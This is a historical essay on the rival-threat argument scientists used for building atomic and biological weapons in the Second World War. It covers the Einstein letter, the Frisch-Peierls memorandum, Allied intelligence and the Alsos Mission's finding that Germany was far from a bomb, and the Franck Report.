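# How Scientists' Wartime Reasons for Building Weapons Held Up After the War

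## The argument that a rival would build the weapon first

During the Second World War, scientists in the United States, Britain and Canada worked on atomic bombs and biological weapons. Many of them said they did so because an enemy, usually Nazi Germany, would otherwise have the weapon first. This is the rival-threat justification for building a dangerous technology, and it persuaded some people who disliked weapons. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, in *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), describes the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard as a pacifist who nevertheless wanted atomic weapons developed before Nazi Germany had them. People continued to use the argument after the war. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay for people concerned about the dangers of artificial intelligence, compares the physicists of 1939 with AI researchers who may come to believe that they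 are racing China.

### The letter of 1939 and the memorandum of 1940

Scientists in Germany discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus, in December 1938. If each split released neutrons that split more nuclei, the result would be a chain reaction, and perhaps a bomb. Henry Smyth, a physicist who wrote the American government's official account of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), recalled that American-born physicists "hardly realized what needed to be done" because they had so little experience of using their science for military purposes. The early pressure to act came from a small group of foreign-born colleagues around Szilard, including Eugene Wigner, Edward Teller and Enrico Fermi. In the spring of 1939 they asked physicists in several countries to stop publishing on fission so that a rival could not learn from their work. The Americans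 and the British agreed, but Frédéric Joliot in France refused, and publication continued for about another year.

On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that Leo Szilard had largely drafted. He told the President that a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium now looked almost certain, and that bombs were "conceivable", though much less certain. One such bomb, carried into a port by boat, might destroy the whole port, but it might be too heavy for an aircraft. He asked for a person whom the President trusted, perhaps acting unofficially, to keep the government in touch with the physicists. He also asked for attention to the supply of uranium ore and for money to speed up experiments that were running on university budgets. He mentioned the rival, Germany, only in the last paragraph, where he wrote that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czech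 mines it had seized, and that the son of a senior German official, von Weizsäcker, worked at the Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American experiments.

This was thin evidence, because both facts could reflect either a bomb project or an interest in uranium as a source of power, the use Einstein himself put first. *Are you really in a race?* overstates the letter by describing it as a call for a Manhattan Project, since Einstein nowhere asked the government to build a bomb. Firmer news came in March 1940, when he reported in a second letter, reprinted in *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1997), that German uranium research had become secret and had spread to Berlin's Institute of Physics. The German government had taken over the institute and sent its director away. Washington still spent little. According to Smyth, the Army and Navy provided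 $6,000 in February 1940, and by November 1941 the government had approved sixteen projects worth about $300,000 in all. At the time, one wartime laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million dollars.

Meanwhile in Britain, two refugee physicists at Birmingham had made the argument more fully. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) calculated that about a pound of uranium-235, the light isotope that makes up some 0.7% of natural uranium, would be enough for a bomb as powerful as 1,000 tons of dynamite. They had no information that anyone else had thought of this, but they reasoned that Germany might well be working on it because all the theory was in print. Finding out would be difficult, since an isotope separation plant could be small enough to escape notice. They argued that no shelter would protect people on a large scale,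 and that the best reply to a German bomb would therefore be "a counter-threat with a similar bomb". Because separation would take several months at the very best, a government that waited for proof would start too late. They concluded that Britain should begin production at once, "even if it is not intended to use the bomb".

The American Nuclear Society, in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, interprets this reasoning as an early version of mutually assured destruction, the Cold War idea that each side refrains from attack because the other could destroy it in return. The reasoning requires only that a German bomb be possible and hard to detect, and that delay be very dangerous. It therefore needs no evidence of a German bomb, and a lack of news from Germany could not count against it.

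Frisch and Peierls admitted that their figure for the critical size, the smallest quantity of uranium that would explode, rested on unconfirmed theory. Separating enough uranium for a bomb took a massive industrial complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, a town that grew to about 75,000 people, and was not finished until mid-1945. A plant of that size is hard to hide and slow to build, which undercuts the claims that spies would miss it and that months would decide the matter. The two men could hardly have known this in 1940, before anyone had separated uranium on such a scale. They did see a danger that, if nobody in Germany had yet had the idea, any rumour of British interest might put German scientists on the right track.

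### The four premises

The rival-threat justification sounds like a single claim, but it contains four.

- The threat premise holds that the rival is building the technology and could finish in time to matter. Einstein supported it in 1939 by pointing to the halted sales of Czech uranium.
- The remedy premise holds that having the technology first, or as well, would protect against the rival. Frisch and Peierls relied on it when they proposed to meet a German bomb with the threat of a British one.
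- The contribution premise holds that the individual scientist's work changes the outcome. Szilard had fair grounds for it in 1939, when hardly any American-born physicist was pressing the government to act.
- The limit premise, which often goes unspoken, holds that the work will serve only the stated purpose and will stop when the threat ends. Szilard (1945), in *A Petition to the President of the United States*, appealed to it when he and his co-signers wrote that with Germany's defeat the danger of atomic attack "is averted".

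A scientist who uses this justification needs all four premises. The remedy premise can fail even when the threat is real, because a bomb does much less to deter a government that will accept retaliation than one that fears it. Frisch and Peierls did not ask which kind Hitler's was. The contribution premise weakens as a project grows, because one persistent physicist counts for less among thousands than among a handful. It is open to dispute even for 1939. *Are you really in a race?* assumes that the United States would not have made its great effort without the scientists' advocacy. Smyth's account supports this for the scientists as a group but gives the letter itself a small part. He traces the December 1941 decision to expand to a report from the National Academy of Sciences, encouraging news from the British, and the urging of a number of physicists.

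Scientists had the least control over the premise that the weapon's use would be limited. Frisch and Peierls wrote that Britain might build the bomb without intending to use it, and thought the likely civilian deaths might make it unsuitable for Britain to use at all. But they could only hope the government would show this restraint, because nothing in their proposal would have bound it to do so.

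### Reasonable at the time, true in hindsight

Each premise can be judged on whether it was reasonable at the time, meaning that the evidence then available supported it, and on whether it was true in hindsight. Suppose a man smells smoke at night and leads his family into the street, but the smoke turns out to come from a neighbour's bonfire. His belief that the house was on fire was reasonable but false. Another man leaves his house because a bad dream convinces him it will burn down, and that night it does. His belief was true, although he had no good reason to hold it.

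The German bomb resembles the first case. In June 1942 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American war research, and General Wilhelm Styer argued that if a competent group thought four separate methods of making bomb material would work, the enemy could certainly succeed too, given time. Smyth writes that planners had also worried that spring about the Germans being some distance ahead. The inference Bush, Conant and Styer drew was sound given what they knew, but the notes to *The Manhattan Project* record that German work foundered by mid-1942 without leaving the laboratory. Writers who seem to disagree about the episode can sometimes both be right, because some judge whether the fear was reasonable and others whether it was correct. The historian Vince Houghton called the first chapter of a dissertation on American atomic intelligence "A Reasonable Fear", while *Are you really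 in a race?* concludes that the race was "based on a mistake".

Whether it was reasonable to fear that a rival would build the weapon first also depends on the date and on what a scientist could find out. The evidence might have supported the fear in 1940 but not in 1944, and a scientist who kept repeating it without asking for news would no longer be reasonable. General Leslie Groves, the Army officer in charge of the American project, insisted that each worker know only what the job required, so a chemist in Tennessee could not check the fear against intelligence reports.

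Frisch and Peierls raise a harder problem because they never said that a German bomb was likely, only that it was possible and that being caught without an answer would be terrible. A precaution can be sensible even if the danger never comes, as with fire insurance, but that depends on how much harm the precaution does. *Are you really in a race?* judges the harm to be large, estimating that the scientists brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, since no government would easily have justified such spending in peacetime. The decade is a guess about what would have happened otherwise. But neither Einstein's letter nor the memorandum counts the arrival of atomic weapons as a harm at all, so the argument for building them as a precaution is incomplete.

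### The wartime programmes

The Manhattan Project was the American effort, with British and Canadian help, to build an atomic bomb. It was named after the Manhattan District, which the Army Corps of Engineers established in August 1942. The National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* describes three main sites: Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium; Hanford, in Washington State, which made plutonium, the other possible bomb material; and Los Alamos, in New Mexico, where J. Robert Oppenheimer led the scientists who designed the bombs. Much of the early physics was done at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory (the Met Lab), where most of the organised dissent later arose. Hundreds of thousands of people worked on the project, and very few knew its purpose. Many of its leading scientists were refugees. A German law of 7 April 1933 removed political opponents of the Nazis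 and people with a Jewish grandparent from government posts, including university chairs. *The scientific exodus from Nazi Germany* (Physics Today, 2018) cites a finding that German universities dismissed 15% of their physicists, who had accounted for 64% of all citations to German physics. Italy's anti-Semitic laws of 1938 drove out Fermi, whose wife was Jewish. These refugees had reason to dread a German victory, and they knew the talent that remained in Germany. Teller had studied under Werner Heisenberg, and according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, Heisenberg's presence on the German side kept the fear of a German bomb alive.

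Biological weapons use living organisms, or infective material from them, to cause disease in people, animals or crops. Offensive programmes make weapons for use, while defensive programmes work on detection, vaccines and protection. Grunden and Tuovinen (2025), in *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, trace the British programme to a committee the government set up in 1936 after intelligence reports of German work. The programme was defensive until war broke out, then turned towards offence, with anthrax as an early focus. The United States opened its research centre at Camp Detrick, Maryland, in 1943, and the staff grew to about 4,000. The Soviet programme had begun in 1925. Germany's programme stayed small. Japan's began in 1932 and went furthest. Its Unit 731 spread disease in China and killed an estimated 3,000 prisoners at its main research complex. Offensive and defensive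 work were hard to separate in practice. George Merck, in his *Report to the Secretary of War* of January 1946, gave defence as the main aim of the American work, but added that researchers had to study attack to defend against it, and that the country could not rule out retaliating in kind.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | Scientists in Germany discover nuclear fission |
| 2 August 1939 | Einstein signs the letter to Roosevelt |
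| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls write their memorandum |
| August 1942 | The US Army establishes the Manhattan District |
| 8 May 1945 | Germany surrenders |
| 6 August 1945 | The United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima |
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |
| 25 November 1969 | President Nixon announces that the United States renounces biological weapons |

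Work on the atomic bomb continued during the ninety days between Germany's surrender and the bombing of Hiroshima, although the rival that had justified it was defeated. In 1969, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* confined the American biological weapons programme to defensive research, but still allowed study of any offensive methods that a defence might have to counter.

### The evidence

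Intelligence records show what one side knew of the other, but they can miss the most important facts. War on the Rocks recounts how American agencies gave no warning of the 1949 Soviet test. Documents from the time are free of hindsight, but secrecy shaped them. Smyth admits that wartime papers often left out plutonium and even the bomb itself. Secrecy also shapes official reports, as does the need to satisfy the public. Merck's report stated that there was no evidence the enemy had ever used biological weapons, although Japan had used them in China for years. A poll records opinion on a single day, in whatever words the questioner chose. Scientists' decisions to resign or stay are harder to fake than their statements, but people also stay in a job for money, for friends or because they have nowhere else to go. Memoirs and interviews come from people who already know what happened, so Einstein's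 later remark that the letter was "the greatest mistake" of his life is poor evidence of what he believed in 1939. Visitors to a rival's laboratories see only what their hosts let them see. Defectors may have seen everything, but they depend on the goodwill of the government that took them in.

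## Intelligence findings: how close Germany came to an atomic bomb

Germany did not come close to building an atomic bomb, and it never began the kind of project that could have produced one. The Allies learned this in late 1944, about seven months before they tested their own bomb. Until then they judged the threat from rumours, the reputations of German physicists, and the progress of their own laboratories.

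### What the Allies feared, 1939 to 1942

*The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013) traces how fear of a German bomb grew among American scientists. Colleagues who came home from Europe in the summer of 1939 described a large group in Berlin working to separate uranium isotopes. That June, the German physicist Siegfried Flügge published an article on the practical use of nuclear energy, followed by a popular version in a newspaper. Peter Debye, the director whom the German government had sent away from the Berlin physics institute, reached America in January 1940 and reported that almost everyone in Germany who knew atomic physics was now passing through his old building. Germany also controlled a rich uranium mine in Czechoslovakia and, from 1940, the only plant in Europe that made heavy water, which slows neutrons in a nuclear reactor. It still had Heisenberg, who had turned down every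 job offered to him on a 1939 tour of American universities.

By the summer of 1942, American scientists' estimates of the German lead ranged from six months to three years. In June Arthur Compton, who ran the Met Lab, warned Vannevar Bush that Germany might be dropping fission bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. Some of this alarm rested on hearsay. Szilard passed on a false report that the Germans already had a chain reaction going, which a friend of his had heard from the son of a German physicist. Compton also feared bombs that would scatter radioactive material, and some men on the project sent their families out of Chicago because they expected such an attack at Christmas 1942.

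Much of the rest of the fear came from Americans judging Germany's progress by their own timetable. The chemist Harold Urey reasoned that Germany had a year's start and that an American separation plant would take two years to build, so Germany would have one by the summer of 1943. He assumed that the German project was like the American one and used no information from Germany about its progress. Houghton gives the same explanation for why the fear peaked in 1942, when American physicists convinced themselves that a bomb would work. In December 1942 Bush admitted to the Secretary of War that "almost no real information is available", but he still thought it entirely possible that Germany was six months or a year ahead.

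By then Germany had moved away from building a bomb. In December 1941, with the Russian campaign going badly, the authorities ordered an end to research that would not produce results during the war. The Army handed its uranium work back to a civilian research council, and in June 1942 the scientists in charge decided that isotope separation was too hard to attempt in wartime. They turned to reactors, mainly to power ships.

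### British doubts

In Britain, Peierls had begun to check the fear of a German bomb that he had helped to start. A large bomb project would occupy a country's best nuclear physicists, so he read the German journals to see what they were publishing. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, report that he found no sign of a crash programme and called his findings "reassuring". German journals printed some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by people a bomb project would have needed. Heisenberg published a book on cosmic rays, and Soviet scientists inferred from it that Germany was not working on a bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a refugee physicist who worked with Peierls, examined a German paper on isotope separation in about late 1941 and judged it of little practical value. In August 1942 the two men surveyed six months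 of German literature and were not much alarmed.

Some British scientists therefore had doubts before 1943, although nobody treated these doubts as proof. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), a popular account, reports that by the summer of 1942 a Norwegian informant had told the British that the heavy water was going to only two addresses, a research institute in Berlin and a factory in Leipzig. It blames Britain for not telling the Americans and suggests that the news might have prevented the atomic age. Two addresses are too little evidence for that claim. They pointed to work at the laboratory stage, but American work was also at that stage in the summer of 1942.

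The Americans had no regular link with British atomic intelligence until January 1944, when General Groves sent officers to London. The news that reached them earlier tended to be alarming, such as word in December 1941 that Germany was using Norwegian heavy hydrogen in a material fit for a reactor. The Americans also had their own supply of German journals, smuggled out through neutral countries. German scientists were openly publishing on subjects that American censors had forbidden, and American intelligence officers concluded that this was a trick to make the Allies relax.

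In March 1944 Oppenheimer wrote to Robert Furman, the officer who ran Groves's foreign intelligence, about a newly published German paper on uranium-238. Taken at face value, the paper put the Germans very far behind, but he warned that the ignorance in it might be "deliberate or a feigned". The suspicion was reasonable, since governments at war do plant false papers. But an analyst who explains every harmless paper as a deception cannot find out that the threat is small. Frisch and Peierls had already reasoned in 1940 that silence from Germany proved nothing, so treating German publications as possible deceptions meant that neither could count as evidence of a small threat.

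### The Alsos Mission

In September 1943 General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, asked Groves to take over all foreign atomic intelligence. Groves sent the Alsos Mission, a team of soldiers and scientists, to Italy that December and to France in August 1944, close behind the fighting troops. According to the New York Review of Books, German heavy water was one of the worrying signs that led to the mission, because nobody could think of any use for it except a chain reaction. Colonel Boris Pash commanded the mission. Its chief scientist was Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch-born physicist who knew many of the German physicists personally. He knew nothing about the American project, so he could not reveal its secrets if the Germans captured him.

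The first findings were mixed. In Paris on 25 August 1944, the team reached Frédéric Joliot, who believed the Germans had made little progress, although Goudsmit thought Joliot knew nothing about work inside Germany. In Brussels, a mining company disclosed that it had shipped more than 1,000 tons of refined uranium to Germany since the occupation began.

Pash entered Strasbourg on 25 November 1944. Germany had set up a model university there, and its physicists included Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the official's son whom Einstein had mentioned to Roosevelt. Von Weizsäcker had gone, but Pash found six other scientists in a hospital, dressed as medical staff. They told him nothing useful, but the papers they and their colleagues had left behind were far more helpful. Goudsmit arrived on 3 December and read through private letters that were not secret, mostly gossip between colleagues. One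 letterhead gave the new address and telephone number of Heisenberg's institute, which had moved to Hechingen in south-western Germany. Goudsmit concluded that Germany had not separated uranium-235 in any useful quantity. As late as August 1944 its physicists had only recently begun serious reactor work and were still some way from a self-sustaining chain reaction, which Fermi's team had achieved in Chicago in December 1942. Goudsmit thought the Germans stood about where the Americans had stood in 1940.

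Goudsmit's inference was strong but not conclusive, because letters from one university might not have mentioned a separate project run by the Army or by industry. Later finds strengthened it. At Heidelberg in the spring of 1945, the physicist Walther Bothe listed the whole German effort for Goudsmit: Bothe's own group, Heisenberg with ten physicists, and three smaller teams, one of them a man and his wife. The list left out an Army laboratory at Stadtilm, where the mission soon afterwards found uranium and a pit for a planned reactor in the cellar of an old schoolhouse. Goudsmit compared the operation to that of a rather poor university. At Haigerloch, near Hechingen, the Allies found Heisenberg's last reactor in a cave. It had never sustained a chain reaction.

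### Who learned the news, and when

The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says that Goudsmit had reached his conclusion by November 1944. Since he did not get to Strasbourg until 3 December, early December is the safer date. He and Pash took the news in person to Bush, who was visiting France. Bush passed it to General Walter Bedell Smith, Eisenhower's chief of staff, who had asked whether the army should speed up its attack and accept heavier casualties to end the war before Germany could use an atomic bomb. Bush told Smith that Eisenhower "could take a couple more years, if necessary". This is better evidence of what Bush believed than anything in his memoirs, because lives would have depended on the advice.

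Groves's organisation was more cautious. When Heisenberg lectured in Zurich on 18 December, Moe Berg, an American intelligence agent, sat in the audience with a pistol and orders to kill him if he became convinced that a German bomb was near. Berg heard Heisenberg say at dinner that Germany had almost certainly lost the war, and let him go. In March 1945 Groves wrote to the head of Army intelligence that the Strasbourg papers tended to confirm that "the Germans are now behind us". Preston (2017), in a student history paper, argues that the Allies learned only shortly before Germany's surrender that there was no threat. This is compatible with Houghton's account, since Allied leaders had good evidence in December 1944 and were close to certain by the following April.

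Only officers and senior administrators received the news through official channels, because Groves's secrecy rules kept it from the laboratories. Some scientists heard anyway, including Joseph Rotblat, who left Los Alamos at the end of 1944. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, describes a gradual change in the project over these years, from building a deterrent against Germany to building a weapon for first use against Japan. Scientists who had not heard the news could keep working for a reason their superiors no longer held.

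Furman had expected to close the Alsos Mission once it established how close Germany was to a bomb, and Goudsmit wrote to his wife that he might be home around Christmas. Instead, the Army gave the mission more staff and equipment in January 1945. Germany had not yet surrendered, but the American officers in charge of atomic intelligence already saw the Soviet Union as a rival. The mission's main task became keeping German uranium, laboratories and physicists away from the Soviet Union, whose progress American intelligence would later badly misjudge. On 15 March, 612 American bombers attacked a uranium works at Oranienburg, north of Berlin, because the Soviet army was going to reach it first.

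### How far an estimate should fall

An example with invented numbers shows how much the Strasbourg papers should have reduced a reasonable person's fear of a German bomb. Suppose that in the autumn of 1944 a chemist at the Met Lab thinks there is a 20% chance that Germany has a serious bomb programme, which is odds of 1 to 4. She reads the Strasbourg papers and judges that such papers are 20 times likelier to turn up if there is no programme than if there is one. Using Bayes' rule, the standard way of revising a probability in the light of evidence, she divides the odds by 20 and gets 1 to 80, or a probability of about 1.2%.

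By the same rule, a harmless paper should lower her estimate less if she suspects a trick. If she thinks Germany would probably publish harmless papers to hide a programme, such a paper might be only twice as likely without a programme as with one, and her estimate would fall only from 20% to about 11%. If she thinks a harmless paper is equally likely in both cases, her estimate stays at 20%. It also stays there if nobody tells her about Strasbourg, but that is not a fault in her reasoning.

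Even a 1.2% chance of Hitler having an atomic bomb could justify sending an agent to a lecture, but it is a much weaker reason to build one.

### Whether Germany could have built a bomb

A rival that is not building a weapon might still be able to build one quickly. To find out whether Germany could have done so, Popp and colleagues take costs, staffing and timing from two real projects, the Manhattan Project and Germany's V-2 rocket, rather than inventing a German bomb project. Both formally began in mid-1942. The Manhattan Project cost two billion dollars and the V-2 cost two billion marks. A mark was worth 40 American cents, and the German economy was about 44% the size of the American one, so each project took up a similar share of its country's economy. They treat the V-2's 60,000 concentration camp prisoners and forced labourers, a third of whom died, as the upper limit of the workforce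 that Germany could have given to a bomb.

The German uranium project had an estimated budget of 10 million marks for the whole war, one two-hundredth of what Germany spent on the V-2. In a 1967 interview that Houghton quotes, Heisenberg remembered only about 5 million.

| | Manhattan Project | German uranium project |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $2 billion | About 10 million marks ($4 million) |
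| Uranium metal | 100,000 kg in one pilot reactor at Oak Ridge | About 13,700 kg made during the whole war |
| Heavy water | About 6,300 kg in its first heavy-water reactor | About 1,400 kg in Heisenberg's last reactor |

Popp and colleagues conclude that a uranium bomb was out of Germany's reach. The plants at Oak Ridge cost about $1.2 billion, or 1.5 times the cost of the V-2 program at the wartime exchange rate. One of them used nearly $8 million worth of electricity, about twice the entire German uranium budget. By the end of the war, Oak Ridge was using close to 1% of all American electricity. Germany generated less than a third as much electricity as the United States and would have had to run such plants under Allied bombing. German scientists tried to enrich uranium on a small scale. They gave up one method in the autumn of 1941 because it hardly worked with uranium gas, and their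 work on centrifuges never got beyond experiments.

A plutonium bomb was a more realistic prospect. A reactor turns some of its ordinary uranium into plutonium, and because plutonium is a different element, chemists can separate it without the enormous plants needed to separate uranium isotopes. Groves had thought Germany would most likely take this route because he expected the Nazis to save time by exposing prisoners to the radiation. Hanford, where the Americans made their plutonium, cost about $390 million, roughly half as much as the V-2. Germany might have found the money, but it lacked the time. German physicists learned that the new element existed from an American article in June 1940. To change the course of the war, a few bombs would have had to be ready by the Allied landings of June 1944, or by the end of that year at the latest. A 100-megawatt reactor, far larger than anything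 Germany attempted, would have needed about 80 days to make the six kilograms of plutonium used in the Nagasaki bomb. Engineers would then have had to extract the plutonium from intensely radioactive fuel, probably in caverns, and work out how to detonate it, which was the hardest problem Los Alamos faced.

Until they had a working reactor, the Germans needed a cyclotron to study plutonium. A cyclotron accelerates particles and can make tiny samples of new elements. In 1939 the United States had nine, and Germany had none of any size. American scientists worried about the cyclotrons that Germany captured in Copenhagen and Paris. Heisenberg and von Weizsäcker blocked a plan to bring the Copenhagen cyclotron to Germany, and another German physicist, Wolfgang Gentner, kept the uranium researchers from using the one in Paris.

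Popp and colleagues find that Germany might have built a few plutonium bombs, though with a very low chance of success, if it had begun a coordinated, all-out project by about the middle of 1940. At that point it had just defeated France and saw no need for new weapons. This is the best case for Germany, because they assume no major delays, though the American project had them. Their finding makes the early fear look more sensible. Germany still had time to start when Frisch and Peierls wrote their memorandum in March 1940, but it was already two years too late when the US Army set up the Manhattan District in August 1942. Nobody in Washington could have known that, because American scientists assumed that Germany had started in earnest in 1939.

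Germany was also not racing the Allies to build a bomb. According to Houghton, Hitler knew nothing of the American and British programmes. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, cautions that Germany's failure to build a bomb does not prove that its officials were unaware of the Allied work, because they may have had reports and not believed them. Either way, no German leader ordered a major effort in response.

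### Whether the German scientists tried

Historians still disagree about whether German physicists tried to build an atomic bomb. The historian Mark Walker argues that the answer depends on what "try" means. In his view, the Nazi state did not make an enormous industrial effort, but the scientists worked as hard as they could with the materials they had.

Popp and colleagues argue that the German authorities never had a sound basis for deciding on a bomb, because nobody in Germany did what Frisch and Peierls had done in a few days. They find no German work on the fission of uranium-235 by fast neutrons, which is what makes a bomb explode, and no study of plutonium. Heisenberg's description of a nuclear explosive takes up half a page of a 42-page report on reactors, and it is closer to a description of a reactor running out of control. An Army report of February 1942 praised plutonium in its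 introduction and conclusion, but the technical chapters show that nobody had followed the idea up. On plutonium, Walker replies that the chemist Otto Hahn tried hard to make samples. Popp and colleagues answer that without a cyclotron Hahn could have made only immeasurably small amounts.

Two of the three have disputed Walker's interpretation since 2015, so they are judging a dispute they are part of. The disagreement matters a good deal to our view of Heisenberg but very little to the threat premise, because both sides agree that Germany never attempted the industrial effort a bomb required.

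Some of the best evidence of what the German scientists knew comes from Farm Hall, a house in England where the British held ten of them after the war and secretly recorded their conversations. The transcripts became public in 1992. The scientists heard about Hiroshima there, and Popp and colleagues are struck by how little they understood of what a bomb was. Heisenberg said he had "always known" a bomb could be made with uranium-235 and fast neutrons, yet he had not worked out how much uranium it would need. Walker attributes this to temporary confusion. The London Review of Books' *War on Heisenberg* treats the same recordings as further evidence that the physicists had been reluctant to build a bomb. The recordings are more candid than memoirs, but the speakers were prisoners who had just learned that their rivals had beaten them, and they had good reason to look for a flattering explanation.

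The German physicists soon offered a moral explanation for their failure to build a bomb. At Farm Hall, von Weizsäcker suggested that they had failed because, on principle, they had not wanted to succeed, and Hahn told him he did not believe it. In the 1950s Heisenberg gave a subtler version in a letter to the journalist Robert Jungk, whose book *Brighter than a Thousand Suns* spread it widely. Heisenberg wrote that the difficulty of making bombs gave the physicists a decisive influence, since they could tell the government that none would be ready during the war. That forecast was correct for uranium bombs. But the letter makes an honest technical judgement look like a moral stand, when giving a government an accurate forecast does not sabotage its plans.

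Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist whom Heisenberg had visited in occupied Copenhagen in September 1941, remembered their meeting differently. In a letter he drafted after reading Jungk but never sent, Bohr wrote that Heisenberg had given him the firm impression that Germany was doing everything it could to develop atomic weapons under Heisenberg's leadership. Both accounts date from more than a decade after the meeting. But Bohr also described it to Furman in December 1943, and if he told the same story then, the Americans had heard from a trusted witness that Heisenberg was building a bomb. The people who feared Heisenberg did not learn of any reluctance he felt. Goudsmit, who had written harshly about Heisenberg, later apologised to him for maligning him.

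### Claims of a hidden German bomb

A few writers claim that Germany built a bomb and that the evidence has stayed hidden. The Rider Institute (2025) lists alleged test explosions on the Baltic coast in October 1944, in Poland about a month later and in Thuringia in March 1945. It also lists an alleged design for a hydrogen bomb. In 2005 the German historian Rainer Karlsch used documents from Moscow to argue for a different kind of device, which Popp and colleagues dismiss as physically impossible.

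Historians reject claims of a secret German bomb mainly because a bomb needs kilograms of enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes a huge separation plant or a large working reactor. The Alsos Mission collected about 400 secret reports, questioned the leading scientists and searched their laboratories, and found no trace of even a preliminary stage of bomb development. Germany did not make enough uranium metal in the whole war to fill the American pilot reactor. A secret bomb would also have had to be kept from Heisenberg and the others at Farm Hall, who were astonished by Hiroshima. Reports that people at the time believed in a German bomb are weak evidence, since many Americans believed in one too. *Bad history meets bad journalism* (2015), a post on Wellerstein's blog Restricted Data, says that archives may still hold surprises about the German programme but that "big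 claims need big evidence".

### The threat premise on both tests

From 1939 to 1942, the belief that Germany threatened to build an atomic bomb was reasonable but false. Germany had discovered fission, held uranium and heavy water, and employed some of the best physicists in the world. If its leaders had decided on an all-out plutonium project by mid-1940, they would have had a small chance of success. Many people also believed that Germany was ahead, but the grounds for this were much weaker. They mostly took American progress and added a year or two for the German head start. Peierls showed that a careful reader of open journals could reach a calmer, though still uncertain, view at the time.

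The belief that Germany was close to an atomic bomb had always been false, and after the Strasbourg papers it was also unreasonable for anyone who knew what they contained. Bush and Groves knew from December 1944, but most of the scientists in the laboratories did not. A scientist who still gave the German bomb as his reason for working in January 1945 was mistaken, but he was unreasonable only if he had heard the news or had passed up a chance to ask.

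## Documents written before Hiroshima: the Franck Report and the Szilard petition

Between Germany's surrender in May 1945 and the bombing of Hiroshima in August, scientists at the Met Lab wrote two secret appeals about the weapon they had helped to make. They sent the Franck Report to Secretary of War Henry Stimson and addressed the Szilard petition to President Harry Truman. In both they treated the German threat as over. They questioned whether the United States should use the bomb, though they did not question the decision to build it, and they warned of what would follow if it were used. They chose their arguments to persuade officials.

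### Bohr's warnings in 1944

Niels Bohr had warned the British and American leaders about an arms race a year earlier, while Germany was still fighting. He had escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and seen the American work. On 16 May 1944 he met Winston Churchill, who was visibly irritated. Six days later, *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (1944) described the project's success and warned that the new weapons could change relations and competition between nations. Roosevelt was more receptive when they met on 26 August, and promised to raise the matter with Churchill. In *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950), Bohr recalled his hope that early talks among the wartime allies would create enough confidence for them to cooperate on other matters too.

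On 7 September 1944 Bohr put his case to Roosevelt again in a letter, which a Soviet physics journal printed in *On the fortieth anniversary of the victory of the Soviet people* (1985). He wrote that the course of the war had "probably removed any danger" of a German atomic weapon. He was more concerned about other countries. Physicists everywhere had understood the principles before the war, and any leak about American success would encourage them to work harder. Once Germany fell, all the victors would have access to its expertise. Bohr wanted an agreement on control in good time, and thought that scientists who had worked together before the war could help explain the stakes to other governments.

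Roosevelt and Churchill rejected this advice on 19 September. They agreed to keep the project secret, and noted that when a bomb was ready they might perhaps, "after mature consideration", use it against the Japanese. They also ordered an inquiry into Bohr's activities to make sure he leaked nothing, particularly to the Russians. Three days later Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush that Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court judge, had come to him very worried about how the government would handle the project after the war. According to *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944), the President had apparently pretended not to know what Frankfurter was talking about.

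The two leaders were therefore considering Japan as a target more than two months before Goudsmit read the Strasbourg papers. Scientists who assumed the work would stop when the German threat ended were already wrong about their governments' intentions, though hardly any of them could have known.

### The committee and its argument

On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, a group that advised Stimson on atomic energy, concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Arthur Compton briefed the Met Lab staff on the committee's findings the next day. He then appointed panels of scientists to consider the future of atomic energy, and James Franck chaired the one on social and political questions.

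Franck was a Nobel laureate who had tested gas masks for the German army in the First World War. In 1933 he resigned his university post to protest the Nazis' laws against Jews. In *James Franck*, his grandson, the physicist von Hippel (2010), writes that when Compton recruited him after Pearl Harbor, Franck made it a condition that, if nobody else had built a bomb by the time theirs was ready, he could give his views on its use to someone at the highest level of government. Before he began work, Franck was trying to make sure that the limit premise would at least get a hearing.

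Franck wrote a first draft on 5 June. The chemist Eugene Rabinowitch drafted the final report, dated 11 June, for a committee of seven that also included Szilard and the chemist Glenn Seaborg. Rabinowitch later credited Franck and Szilard with the report's emphasis on not using the bomb against Japan.

In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) first accepted a responsibility that scientists had usually disclaimed. Scientists had often provided a defence against the weapons they created, but Franck and his colleagues could promise none against the atomic bomb. They then considered three ways the United States might try to stay safe without an international agreement.

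The Franck Report argued that secrecy could work for only a few years. It reasoned that the British knew almost everything, the French could catch up quickly, and Russian scientists had understood the basic facts in 1940. When peace came, people from the project would scatter to universities and continue related research. Officials already accepted much of this. *Memorandum discussed with the President* (Stimson, 1945), dated 25 April, told Truman that no other nation could reach the American position for some years, but that it was "practically certain" the United States could not hold it indefinitely.

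The Franck Report also argued that controlling the world's uranium would not work. Canada, Belgium and Britain controlled the largest known deposits, but not the Czech mines. Russia was already mining radium, which occurs in uranium ore, and with a fifth of the world's land it probably had large uranium reserves.

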